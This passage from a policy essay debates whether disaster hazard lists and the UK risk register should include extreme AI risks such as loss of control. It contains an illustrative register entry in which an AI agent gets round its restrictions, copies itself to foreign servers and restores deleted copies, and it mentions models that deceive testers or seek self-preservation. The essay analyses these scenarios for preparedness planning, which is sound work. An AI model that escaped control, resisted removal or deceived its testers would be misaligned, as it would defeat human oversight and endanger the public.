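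- wars between states
- environmental damage caused by conflict

This is weak evidence about which hazards are most dangerous. Agreement doesn't measure likelihood, and a few like-minded specialists could put an obscure hazard above one that far more people worry about. Harmful algal blooms are among the ten, but the worst outcome the note describes for them is a "major environmental crisis", which is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity that the note uses as a marker of global catastrophe.

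AI could not have been one of the ten because it was not among the 302 hazards. Respondents instead named AI and climate change as important drivers of risk missing from the list. Stauffer and colleagues suggested that these drivers were probably left out because each covers a collection of hazards or is still emerging.

They described AI as a "transformative process" that could make other hazards worse. It could help someone create a deadlier pathogen, for instance, or lead governments to escalate a conflict by mistake. But they also called AI an existential risk "in and of itself", and discussed future systems that might improve themselves or try to preserve themselves in pursuit of opaque goals. If AI only worsens other hazards, it could be added to the hazard list's entries for pandemics, cyberattacks and war. But if a system that escapes control is dangerous in its own right, none of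 those entries covers the danger properly. They did not draft an AI entry, but they suggested that the experts updating the profiles consider the gap.

They also doubted that disaster agencies should handle global catastrophic and existential risks. Because of the scale of these risks, they wrote, responsibility should probably sit with central parts of government rather than add to the burden on emergency authorities. They criticised risk assessments for prioritising the most likely and most frequent events, and the usual definition of a large-scale disaster for taking too little account of global catastrophes.

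*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a background review that UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned for the note, also singled out advanced technologies such as AI as an area with significant governance gaps. It found that governance of existential and global catastrophic risks usually develops one hazard at a time and is much further advanced for some than for others. Treaties cover nuclear and biological weapons, although enforcement is often weak. Asteroids are covered by an international warning network, which went into action when one discovered in late 2024 briefly seemed to have more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.

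### The 2025 hazard list

Experts finished updating the profiles in 2025. According to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations took part, and the new list has 281 hazards in eight groups. None of the 281 titles in PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) mentions AI, though an individual profile could still refer to it, for example as a tool for attackers. The table shows the entries closest to AI.

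| Group | Hazards in 2025 | Entries that an AI catastrophe might involve |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 83 | Biological agents, smallpox, pandemic influenza |
| Meteorological and hydrological | 53 | None |
| Technological | 50 | Seven cyber hazards, critical infrastructure failure, power outage, nuclear agents |
| Chemical | 27 | Chemical warfare agents |
| Geological | 25 | None |
| Environmental | 24 | None |
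| Extraterrestrial | 10 | None |
| Societal | 9 | International armed conflict, financial shock, civil unrest |

The list therefore covers much of the harm that AI could cause. If an AI system shut down a power grid, officials could record the event as a power outage, but they would have no heading for the cause. If the same system then disrupted banks and water supplies, the records could show several separate hazards.

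The revision may have made AI accidents slightly harder to place. The 2021 list had eight cyber hazards, some of which, such as software misconfiguration and problems with connected devices, can cause harm without an attacker. The technological team replaced five of the eight with four new entries, all kinds of deliberate attack: advanced persistent threats, denial of service, supply chain attacks and social engineering. The entry on the Internet of Things also disappeared, though it had been among the ten hazards in the briefing note.

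In their account of the update, UNDRR and the International Science Council do not discuss AI as a hazard or explain its absence. They mention machine learning as a technology that could help make the profiles easier for software to use. The original rules for the list may explain why AI is missing. A hazard had to be able to affect a community, have "measurable spatial and temporal components", and be something people could act on in advance and in response. The experts also left out complex human activities they could not reduce to a few hazards, and underlying drivers of risk such as climate change.

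An escaped AI system could easily meet the first condition. It might meet the second if investigators could establish when it escaped and which computers it was running on, but a gradual loss of human control would have no clear start or location. For the third, developers can test models and restrict access to them beforehand, but plans for responding afterwards are much less developed. The UK Government only began work on its own response plans in October 2026.

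The rule against listing drivers of hazards is probably the biggest obstacle to adding AI. Climate change has no entry, but heatwaves, sea level rise and permafrost loss do. Treating AI the same way would mean listing its effects, many of which already have entries, but not AI itself. That would work reasonably well for misuse but badly for loss of control, where the AI system's behaviour is the hazard.

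AI's short track record may also have counted against it. The team that revised the chemical hazards paid particular attention to the scale and frequency of past events. It gave ammonium nitrate its own entry because of the number and size of past explosions, and decided that phosphine did not need one because incidents had been much smaller. If the technological team reasoned the same way, AI would have had little chance of an entry in 2025, because the incidents with AI agents that governments discussed the following year had not yet happened.

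Adding AI later would be administratively simple. The numbering in the 2025 list leaves room for new hazards in each cluster. The cyber hazards run from TL0101 to TL0107, for example, so an AI entry could become TL0108 without renumbering. The reviewers added space debris and tunnel failure this time. UNDRR and the International Science Council recommended that future reviews examine some categories more closely for emerging hazards.

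### After 2030

Governments will need to decide what follows the Sendai Framework when it ends. In *Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, a February 2026 draft, the international research programme Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR) expects negotiations to begin in 2027. The draft recommends research on emerging risks and extreme hazards, but it discusses AI as a tool for predicting disasters and analysing risks in real time. IRDR has no vote in the negotiations, so its draft is weak evidence of what governments will propose.

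Countries that want the next framework to mention extreme AI risks will have to compete for attention. IRDR reports limited or no progress on four of the seven existing targets. A new agreement will also need broad political consensus, which may be hard to reach given Mishra's question in 2023 about whether to spread fear of AI or encourage its development.

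## The case for listing extreme AI risks as hazards

Supporters of listing want governments to treat an AI catastrophe much as they treat a pandemic, with an entry in the national risk assessment, a written scenario and a named department that has to plan for it. Most came to AI through a wider complaint about how governments handle rare disasters. The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson made that complaint in a 2023 paper on what national risk assessments leave out. A House of Lords select committee formed during the Covid-19 pandemic made similar criticisms of the UK system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), after hearing 85 witnesses and reading a restricted version of the secret national assessment. Two organisations that work on extreme risks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain and the advocacy group Global Shield, have pressed governments for similar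 changes. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) made the case for Australia in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

These groups do not agree on everything. The Lords committee heard evidence about AI but did not recommend an AI entry, and it thought a bare list of risks was "of limited use". But it wanted a short list of very high-consequence risks, and most of the arguments below are reasons to put AI on such a list.

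### Consistency

National risk registers already include rare, severe events such as major volcanic eruptions and extreme solar storms. If officials list these because the potential harm justifies planning despite the low likelihood, they should list any other danger that meets the same test. Supporters of listing extreme AI risks think these risks meet it.

Boyd and Wilson measure risks by expected deaths, the chance of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A flood that kills 100 people and has a 1% chance of happening each year has an expected toll of one death a year. A catastrophe that would kill all of the UK's roughly 69 million people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year has an expected toll of about 690 deaths a year. A 1 in 100,000 chance was the minimum likelihood in the older UK method, so even a risk that barely qualified could have a higher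 expected toll than many familiar ones.

Using simple estimates, Boyd and Wilson found that several existential risks had a higher expected toll than all common natural hazards combined. For some of these risks, this was true even when they counted only people alive today and looked only one year ahead, so the argument does not depend on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They called omitting these risks a "critical process error".

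The omission is common. Boyd and Wilson examined five national assessments and Kevin Kohler examined nine, and they found few, if any, global catastrophic or existential risks. Norway's assessment mentions that a large eruption could cool the earth by several degrees but does not discuss the effects on the rest of the world. By contrast, the European Commission recommends that countries assess any risk that could cost more than 0.6% of gross national income, however rare, and ideally look 25 to 35 years ahead. RAND's (2024) US assessment also shows that officials can include AI in the same document as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

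International policy has a similar gap. In *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) found that 67 of the 97 mentions of existential risk in the documents they searched were about nuclear war. They urged UN members to address AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes as they already address nuclear war and asteroids.

Officials could answer that AI risks are different in principle because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their likelihood. The older UK method allowed them to set a risk aside when there was too little evidence to assess it. Boyd and Wilson reply that governments already list risks with very uncertain figures. The Swiss assessment put the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020, about 21 times lower, and later evidence from tree rings suggested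 that large storms might be more common after all. The Lords committee also noted that likelihood estimates can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, particularly for deliberate attacks, which the UK still lists.

Past experience can also mislead. Officials had thought a new coronavirus might kill up to 100 people in the UK. In a January 2023 debate, the committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, contrasted this with the actual toll of some 211,000 deaths (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2023).

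This reply shows that uncertainty alone is a poor reason for leaving AI out, but not that AI passes the likelihood test. Scientists can revise a solar storm estimate by studying magnetic records and tree rings, but no comparable evidence exists for an AI catastrophe. Boyd and Wilson accept that two risks with the same estimated likelihood can rest on evidence of very different strength. Their argument is therefore a stronger case for officials to assess the risk and publish their reasons than for any particular conclusion.

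### A department with a duty to plan

In August 2019 part of a dam's spillway collapsed above the town of Whaley Bridge in Derbyshire, and the emergency services evacuated about 1,500 people. They had a plan that showed where the water would go, which roads to close and whom to move. No law required the plan, and according to the House of Lords report, local planners had happened to pay for it with surplus funds. The committee recommended that every reservoir be required to have such a plan.

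Cases like this are the basis for the ownership argument, which is that organisations rarely prepare for an unusual disaster unless it is somebody's job. The UK normally assigns that job by listing the risk in its national assessment, where each risk has a lead department. If loss of control over AI is not listed, there will be a plan for it only if someone decides to write one.

An article in The Strategist described the same problem in Australia. The medicines regulator can deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but in September 2025 nobody was responsible for general-purpose AI, which isn't confined to one industry. The study behind the article consulted 64 experts in AI and governance, and between 78% and 93% of them, depending on the threat, rated the government's measures inadequate. Surveys like this can attract people who are already worried,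 but the gap in responsibility doesn't depend on their opinions.

The obvious objection in the UK is that a government department is already responsible for the risk. Jarvis told Parliament that the science department, DSIT, keeps an AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. A minister could also appoint someone to plan for an AI emergency without changing the National Risk Register.

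The Lords committee's findings suggest why that would not satisfy supporters. The committee wanted assessments tied to plans, exercises and people accountable for them, and wanted local emergency services to see the plans. Ministers have not mentioned any role for local responders in DSIT's register. A report quoted in ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* also warned that DSIT lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents and risked learning about new harms from the news.

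But the committee also found serious faults in the system to which AI would be added. Nobody formally audited departments' plans, and the Cabinet Office could not compel departments to plan together. One witness said that the Department for Education had no specific policy for a pandemic, even though pandemics were among the highest-priority risks. The committee proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience to audit departments every year and report to Parliament. Without that kind of scrutiny, listing AI would make a department responsible for the risk but might not produce a usable plan.

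### One scale for comparing risks

Governments cannot prepare fully for every risk. To spend where the money prevents the most harm, ministers need to compare risks that officials have assessed in the same way. A minister can look up the scores for a pandemic and a river flood, but has no published score for loss of control over AI. The minister then has to choose between a vaccine stockpile and an AI incident response team by instinct or by which department argues better.

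The study described in The Strategist tried to fill this gap by applying the UK method to AI in Australia. The experts estimated the likelihood and severity of five threats over the next five years: unreliable AI agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of models that anyone can download and modify, easier access to dangerous capabilities such as weapon-building, and loss of control. The article concludes that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence.

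That comparison needs care because the experts estimated the chance of an event causing at least ten deaths or more than $20 million in damage. A global catastrophe would be many millions of times deadlier than an event that kills ten people. The study shows that experts can fill in the UK's form for AI, but it provides little information about the extreme cases.

Boyd and Wilson support comparing risks but criticize the risk matrix, the usual way of showing the comparison. In their example, three risks sit close together in the highest-priority corner, although one has 20 times the expected deaths of another. The UK's top impact score has the same weakness, since an accident that killed 2,000 people and the extinction of humanity would both receive it. Boyd and Wilson would instead rank risks by expected harm, using agreed scenarios and an agreed time period.

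A ranking like that could depend heavily on a guess. If an official cut the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, its expected toll would fall a hundredfold, and no existing evidence could settle which figure was right. Boyd and Wilson's own work shows that rankings can also change with the method. They invented six risks and varied the severity of the scenario, the period (one year or 50), the discount rate (how much less a future loss counts than a present one) and the rule for choosing between risks. The order of priority changed in seven of eight analyses.

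They reply that the same choices already shape every national assessment, usually without the public knowing. They propose stating the assumptions, debating them openly and showing how the ranking of risks changes with them. They also argue that people can only deliberate properly about whether a risk deserves money after someone has assessed it. This argument applies to another Lords committee. In 2024 it called the government's concern about threats to human existence exaggerated and thought cyberattacks and disinformation more important, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. The committee may have been right about priorities, but a single assessment covering all these risks would have made its judgement easier to check.

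### Preparation that serves other disasters

An AI disaster would affect most people through familiar problems, such as a power cut, a hospital without working computers, or an infectious disease. Preparing for these problems is useful whatever causes them, so supporters conclude that money spent preparing for an AI catastrophe would not be wasted even if it never came.

Evidence to the House of Lords committee supports the first part of this argument. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and the risk communication specialist Alexandra Freeman wrote that the knock-on consequences of different disasters are often very similar. Jim Hall, who studies infrastructure, described tests in which 40% of failures in the electricity system spread to other services. He also said that 15% of homes were at risk of flooding, but 60% relied on infrastructure that was itself at risk. A backup generator at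 a water pumping station would therefore help both in a flood and if an AI system shut down the grid.

If the consequences are the same, though, there seems to be little reason to give AI its own entry. The government could prepare for a long power cut regardless of the cause. The committee largely favoured this approach and recommended organising the national assessment around common consequences, with a separate, shorter list for very high-consequence risks and those that need specialised planning.

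Loss of control would need some specialised planning that a flood plan would not include. The House of Lords Library briefing summarises RAND's 2025 advice, which calls for an agreed definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, procedures for AI developers to raise the alarm, and fast containment measures. The briefing also reports a proposal to make cloud computing companies liable for escaped AI systems running on their machines, which would give the companies a reason to find the systems and shut them down.

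Listing AI could also improve planning for the consequences it shares with other risks. UK officials record the greatest plausible scale and duration of each type of consequence across all the risks in the national assessment. Planners use these figures, called the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, to write general emergency plans. If an AI scenario involved a longer or wider outage than any listed risk, leaving it out would make the assumptions too low. The omission would make no difference if another listed risk, such as a national power failure, already set the maximum.

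The overlap also has limits. Generators and stockpiles could help a country through a disaster in which people eventually regain control. They would help much less if an AI system kept attacking repairs, and not at all after extinction.

### Vulnerability and exposure

Disaster planners already use a method that separates a hazard from exposure and vulnerability. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied it to threats to humanity and wrote it as a formula:

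Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability is a way of organising the problem, since nobody has measured the three quantities. Liu and colleagues describe the hazard as what kills people, the vulnerability as how they die, and exposure as the point of contact between the two. Because the terms multiply, reducing any one reduces the risk, and a modest hazard can be disastrous where society is badly exposed.

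For AI, the hazard might be a system that pursues a goal nobody intended. Exposure would include the power networks, banks and laboratories the system can reach. The vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues list include security flaws in computer chips used worldwide, highly centralised electricity grids, and software weaknesses that intelligence services leave unrepaired so they can exploit them. Governments can work on all of these without first settling how likely an AI system is to escape. The argument is that AI fits the method disaster planners already use.

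The main limit, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that some hazards would be so overwhelming that vulnerability and exposure would hardly matter, and prevention would be the only defence. Their examples include a physics experiment that made the earth's surroundings uninhabitable. They do not name AI as one of these hazards, but they describe superintelligence as a system that could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to control it. Better-protected power grids might delay such a system without stopping it.

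They answer that superintelligence could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe but is not necessary for one. For example, AI surveillance could locate nuclear weapons that a country had thought were hidden, which might make nuclear war more likely. Disinformation and unemployment caused by AI could weaken international cooperation so much that governments couldn't handle some other threat. In cases like these, reducing vulnerability could make a large difference.

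The same reasoning complicates the case for listing AI as a hazard. Liu and colleagues criticised researchers for concentrating on hazards, and a government could follow their advice by repairing its power grid without adding AI to a register. An entry would serve their purpose better if it also recorded what an AI system could reach and how easily it could do damage. The Lords committee's proposal to score every risk by vulnerability as well as likelihood would help with that.

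### An illustrative entry

The following draft illustrates how loss of control might appear as an entry in the UK register. It is not a government document and has no scores. It adds a row on exposure and vulnerability, which the register does not usually include.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative text: loss of control of a general-purpose AI system |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | Acute and accidental. A deliberate release would need a separate entry because the UK assesses attacks over a shorter period. |
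| Lead department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with the Cabinet Office as co-leader because the effects would run across government. |
| Scenario | An AI agent that manages a company's computer systems gets round its restrictions and copies itself to rented servers in several countries. It enters the networks of electricity, payment and hospital operators. Engineers remove some copies, but the remaining ones restore them. Power and payments fail repeatedly for several weeks, and people die because hospitals cannot treat them in time. |
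| Key assumptions | The developer takes several days to notice. Nobody is directing the system. Some foreign server companies are slow to cooperate. |
| Exposure and vulnerability | Operators that let AI agents control essential equipment; widely shared software flaws; services that staff can no longer run by hand. |
| Variations | A more capable system defeats every attempt to remove it and gains lasting control, with worldwide consequences that could include extinction. Gradual loss of control belongs in the analysis of chronic risks. |
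| Response capability | Agreed signs of loss of control; a direct line from developers to government; legal powers and foreign contacts for shutting down servers; manual operation of essential services. |
| Recovery | Specialists check and rebuild the affected systems over many months. Operators restore AI access only after testing. |

The main scenario describes a national emergency far short of a global catastrophe, because the UK's reasonable worst-case scenarios leave out highly unlikely extremes. Officials could therefore add AI to the register and name a lead department without assessing the outcome that most concerns Boyd and Wilson, which appears here only as a variation.

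Two of the Lords committee's recommendations would reduce that problem. Three current and former government chief scientific advisers told the committee that some risks need several scenarios, and it recommended presenting more than one where a risk could unfold in different ways. It also recommended a 15-year assessment for the most significant and least likely risks, and more frequent reviews for risks that change quickly. If the government adopted these recommendations, officials would have to assess the more capable system separately and revisit their judgement as AI improved.

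## The case for keeping extreme AI risks out of the hazard lists

People give several reasons for keeping extreme AI risks out of hazard lists, and some of the premises conflict. UK officials treat AI as something that makes other risks worse, which would make a separate entry redundant. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the idea of AI causing a catastrophe against its makers' intentions is too speculative to drive policy. Others would leave the work to the specialists who test and regulate AI, because they think emergency planners can do little to prevent an AI catastrophe. Some also worry, drawing on decades of disaster research, that planning for remote catastrophes will take money and attention from the people whom floods and heat harm every year.

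Many of these arguments are about what an entry should describe or who should own it, and fewer would rule out an entry altogether.

### AI as a driver of other risks

When UK officials call AI a chronic risk, they are also claiming that it does harm through other risks. They treat it like climate change, which has no entry of its own in the register, although heatwaves and floods do. The department responsible for the risk of a cyberattack, for example, accounts for AI's effect on that risk in its own entry.

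Including AI risks in existing entries avoids counting the same harm twice. If the register had one entry for a cyberattack on a water company and another for AI that included AI-assisted cyberattacks, both would count the same loss of water supply. Two departments might also each assume that the other had the plan. Keeping AI inside the water entry leaves the problem with people who understand water systems.

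Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University made a stronger version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accepted that terrorists will probably find some use for AI in making biological weapons. But they thought this doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk, just as online information about weapons doesn't make it an internet risk. Restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment work regardless of where the attacker learned the method. They warned that relabelling existing dangers as AI risks, and prioritising measures aimed at AI, would be "highly counterproductive".

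Their reasoning is clearest with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model has no way to distinguish a marketer from a thief when either asks for a persuasive email, because the harm depends on what the user does with it. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training catch the fraud later, and they work just as well on emails that people write themselves.

The driver argument works well for an AI-assisted attack on a water company. The 2026 register already includes this attack, and AI affects the attackers' capability, which officials already estimate. If they thought AI had raised the chance of an attack from 10% to 30% over two years, the likelihood score would rise from 4 to 5. The response would stay much the same, because it doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware. According to the UK Government's 2026 guide, schools,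 hospitals and care homes might be able to stay open with tankers or bottled water, although an outage lasting weeks could overwhelm the usual arrangements.

Even here, the scoring can hide AI's effect on a risk. The band for a score of 4 runs from 5% to 25%, so AI could raise the chance of an attack from 6% to 24% without changing the score. Separate entries also hide a common cause. Suppose attacks on water and on electricity each have a 10% chance over two years. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If the same new AI tool would enable both, the chance of both could be as high as 10%. The guide does advise infrastructure operators to consider simultaneous power and water failures, but this is in its advice on hostile states, and each risk still has a single score.

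The argument is much weaker for an AI system that acts on its own. In the draft entry in the previous section, nobody directs the AI agent that breaks into hospital and electricity networks. The register's cyberattack entries assume a human attacker whose intent officials can assess. Its entry for a digital resilience failure assumes faulty software that does not resist removal. The instruction to show how AI worsens each acute risk does not help, because no department is responsible for an event that the AI system itself starts.

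The choice of entry would also change the score. If such an incident had a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance would be about 4% over the two-year window used for attacks, which scores 3 for likelihood, and nearly 10% over the five-year window used for accidents, which scores 4. Officials would have to decide whether an incident involving an escaped AI system is more like an attack or an accident before placing it on the matrix.

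Officials could treat AI as they treat climate change, leaving it in the chronic analysis and adding an acute entry for an AI system that escapes control, just as heatwaves have their own entry. Heatwaves happen often, while a large-scale escape has never happened, which could be a reason to leave it out. But officials wrote the digital resilience entry after a single global outage, and AI agents have already caused smaller incidents. The driver argument is a good reason not to have a general entry called "artificial intelligence", but it doesn't rule out an entry for a specific event that an AI system causes.

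### Too speculative for public planning

Narayanan and Kapoor's larger claim, restated in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), is that AI will change the world in roughly the way electricity and the internet did. They argued that a long chain of events lies between a more capable model and any effect on society, because companies have to build products and people have to adopt them. In their view, harm occurs when people deploy AI, which gives governments and firms many chances to intervene. They did not use "normal" to mean harmless or predictable, and they expected AI's social effects to surprise people.

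They define a speculative risk as one where the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is 2024 YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled whether it was on course. They consider nuclear war different because its probability mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and no amount of observation will remove that uncertainty. They classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disaster by pursuing something its makers did not intend, as speculative, and call it by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

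Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about how organisations adopt technology. In one thought experiment, someone tells a powerful AI system to make paperclips, and it seizes the world's resources to make as many as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that nobody would give a system that much power before it had proved itself in less important jobs. A robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would then switch it off and redesign it. One objection is that a system could behave well during testing and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that leading models had already shown some deception, but regarded it as an engineering problem that developers can manage with better tests, monitoring and limits on what the system can access.

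For a government, the strongest form of the argument concerns public authority. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds of AI killing off humanity. A number in a national register would nonetheless appear to rest on the same kind of evidence as a flood estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor have long objected to this, including in a 2024 essay on AI extinction estimates subtitled "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification", which is listed in *At a glance*, an index of their writing. They also argued that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

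*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed the whole category. It was published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses human abilities. The group noted that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group accepted that AI is harder to forecast but thought the difference was only one of degree.

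The AI Futures Project's second objection matters more for disaster planning. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other thought this required too many unproven assumptions and trusted that the world usually changes slowly. The AI Futures Project likened calling a risk speculative to the second school's mistake of treating great uncertainty as evidence of safety. The group admitted that it had picked a case where the worriers were right, and that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It argued that ignoring a risk until the evidence is conclusive is also a choice, and that planners should act on their best current judgement.

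The asteroid is a better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor than Covid-19, because it is their own example. It was a speculative risk by their definition, yet astronomers tracked it and an international warning network responded. Further observations could settle the question only because someone was responsible for making them. AI has no equivalent of a telescope that will give a definite answer, so it is more important to decide who looks for evidence and what they would do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to fund research on AI risks, monitor how people use AI and track its failures.

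Like disaster planners, they also favour resilience, meaning the capacity to limit damage and keep functioning after a shock. Some of the measures they recommend would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and more technical expertise in government. Few supporters of an AI entry would object to any of these.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is different enough to justify extraordinary action by the state. They described such action as having some or all of three features:

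- it restricts an activity because of harm that has not yet happened
- it limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- it bypasses normal government, for example through emergency orders

A register entry is precautionary, but it restricts nothing and officials produce it through an ordinary process, so it easily passes their test. They also admitted that governments have a poor record on resilience, which needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Giving a named department a duty to plan is one ordinary way to tackle that problem, though they did not propose it.

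Governments that focus on resilience still cannot entirely avoid the argument about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously support open model releases, competition between developers and a wider spread of AI for defence, but they acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government that has never assessed this scenario could adopt such policies without weighing that risk.

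The two camps have also agreed on what would settle part of their dispute. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk with three AI 2027 co-authors, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. All five agreed that researchers have not solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions. They wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep current AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also wanted governments to watch for rapid, secret improvements in AI.

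Officials could list a smaller AI incident now without deciding who is right about extinction. They could keep the extinction scenario under review and state in advance which developments would make them reconsider. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a real objection to listing extinction as a planning scenario, but it gives little reason to leave out an AI emergency that a country could survive.

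### The argument for specialist institutions

The UK Government already leaves loss of control over AI to specialists in the science department, as Jarvis told Parliament. Ministers have not published a full argument for this division of labour, but a good one is possible.

The first argument is that a government that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has to influence whether developers delay or withdraw dangerous models. This takes people who can examine the models. The AI Security Institute has them, and in 2024 the UK Government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together universities, intelligence agencies and industry. A local emergency planner has no comparable expertise and could not realistically acquire it.

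Secrecy is another difficulty, because a detailed account of how a model helps with weapons, or how it gets round its restrictions, could help an attacker. Yet police, councils, hospitals and voluntary groups can't follow an emergency plan they haven't seen. Emergency services can also evacuate a street, but they have no legal power to stop a company from training a model and no authority over a data centre abroad.

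Stauffer and colleagues preferred central government to emergency authorities for risks on this scale. In *Catastrophes of the 21st Century*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes familiar disasters from "emergent phenomena", which he argues need quite different strategies. If AI belongs in the second group, adding it to a list designed for storms and floods could encourage the wrong kind of planning.

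The main weakness of this case is that adding a risk to the UK's risk register does not make the fire service responsible for it. The science department, which already makes AI policy, would probably lead on extreme AI risks. The register also contains many risks that emergency planners have no power to prevent. Risk 65, for example, is a nuclear miscalculation between other countries that does not involve the UK or its allies. No council could prevent it, and central government could do so only through diplomacy, yet it has the same likelihood and impact ratings as river flooding.

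Concerns about secrecy also have an established solution. The UK Government keeps its full assessment classified but publishes entries on terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Officials could describe the power cuts and hospital closures that might follow a loss of control over an AI system without revealing how the system might escape.

Prevention may also fail, and then other people have to deal with the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) recommends building the capacity to recover before a crisis because several safeguards can fail together. It separates two quantities that can be combined in a simple formula. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q the chance that humanity avoids an existential outcome after one happens. Then:

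Existential risk from such a catastrophe = p × (1 − Q)

If the chance of a catastrophe (p) is 2% and the chance of recovery (Q) is 80%, both invented figures, the existential risk is 0.4%. Halving p reduces it to 0.2%, and so does raising Q to 90%. Specialists at AI institutes work mainly on p, while backup communications and the ability to run hospitals without AI affect Q. The specialist argument is strongest for scenarios with no chance of recovery, where Q is zero and only prevention can help.

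Emergency planning could even make prevention more effective. To contain an escaped system, a government might have to shut down data centres or disconnect networks that hospitals and banks rely on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that leaders are more likely to act boldly if society can survive the harm containment causes. It also recommends security engineering and infrastructure policies that keep containment physically possible. Much of this work lies outside the AI companies.

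In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor disputed that prevention happens mainly at the developer. They argued that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, so restricting leading companies gains little time. They prefer screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and helping hospitals find weaknesses in their own software. If they are right, AI specialists cannot do the necessary work alone, because it is spread across health, energy, policing and local government.

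The specialist argument is therefore mainly about who should own the risk and what should be published. It supports having the science department lead, the AI Security Institute help write the scenario, and sensitive details stay classified. A short AI entry in the main register could draw on the same scenarios as the science department's register, which would answer most of the concern about duplication.

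### The fear of displacing everyday disasters

Planners have limited staff and money, and familiar disasters already need both. An official who spends a month on an AI scenario has a month less for hazards such as heat and flooding. In its 2026 guide, the UK Government notes that the summer of 2025 was the warmest on record and that heat strains water supplies, energy networks and health services. It also explains that people in poverty often cannot afford flood defences.

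Of the published arguments about scarce resources, the one most directly about AI is in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the American think tank Brookings. It concludes that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks. The argument concerns priorities within AI policy and does not mention floods or heat. It also relies on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician. Agents have advanced a great deal since July 2025, so the argument that there is plenty of time is now much weaker.

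Disaster scholars provide the reasoning for a broader version of this case. According to UNDRR, researchers had begun to study the social, political and economic roots of disasters by the 1960s. Ilan Kelman, a professor of disasters and health at University College London, has developed this approach over many years. In *The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*, Lewis and Kelman (2012) argued that neglecting the long-term causes of vulnerability tends to create new disaster risk. Their examples include discrimination, corruption, environmental degradation and officials who divert public money. On this account, people die in floods partly because of decisions others made long before.

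Kelman argues in *Disaster by Choice* that trying to control natural hazards instead of reducing people's vulnerability makes a major catastrophe more likely (as summarised by van Riet, 2020, in *Book review of 'Disaster by choice'*). For example, people who trust a flood wall may become complacent, keep building behind it, and suffer far more when it fails.

Official measurements can reinforce the neglect. *What We Measure Matters*, a study of reporting under the Sendai Framework, found that the shared indicators count deaths and financial losses but not vulnerability or the capacity to cope. This draws attention away from the inequality and exploitation that put people in danger. *Power, Prestige & Forgotten Values*, a RADIX manifesto by disaster researchers, says that research does not always reflect local realities and calls for the field to reconsider how it allocates resources.

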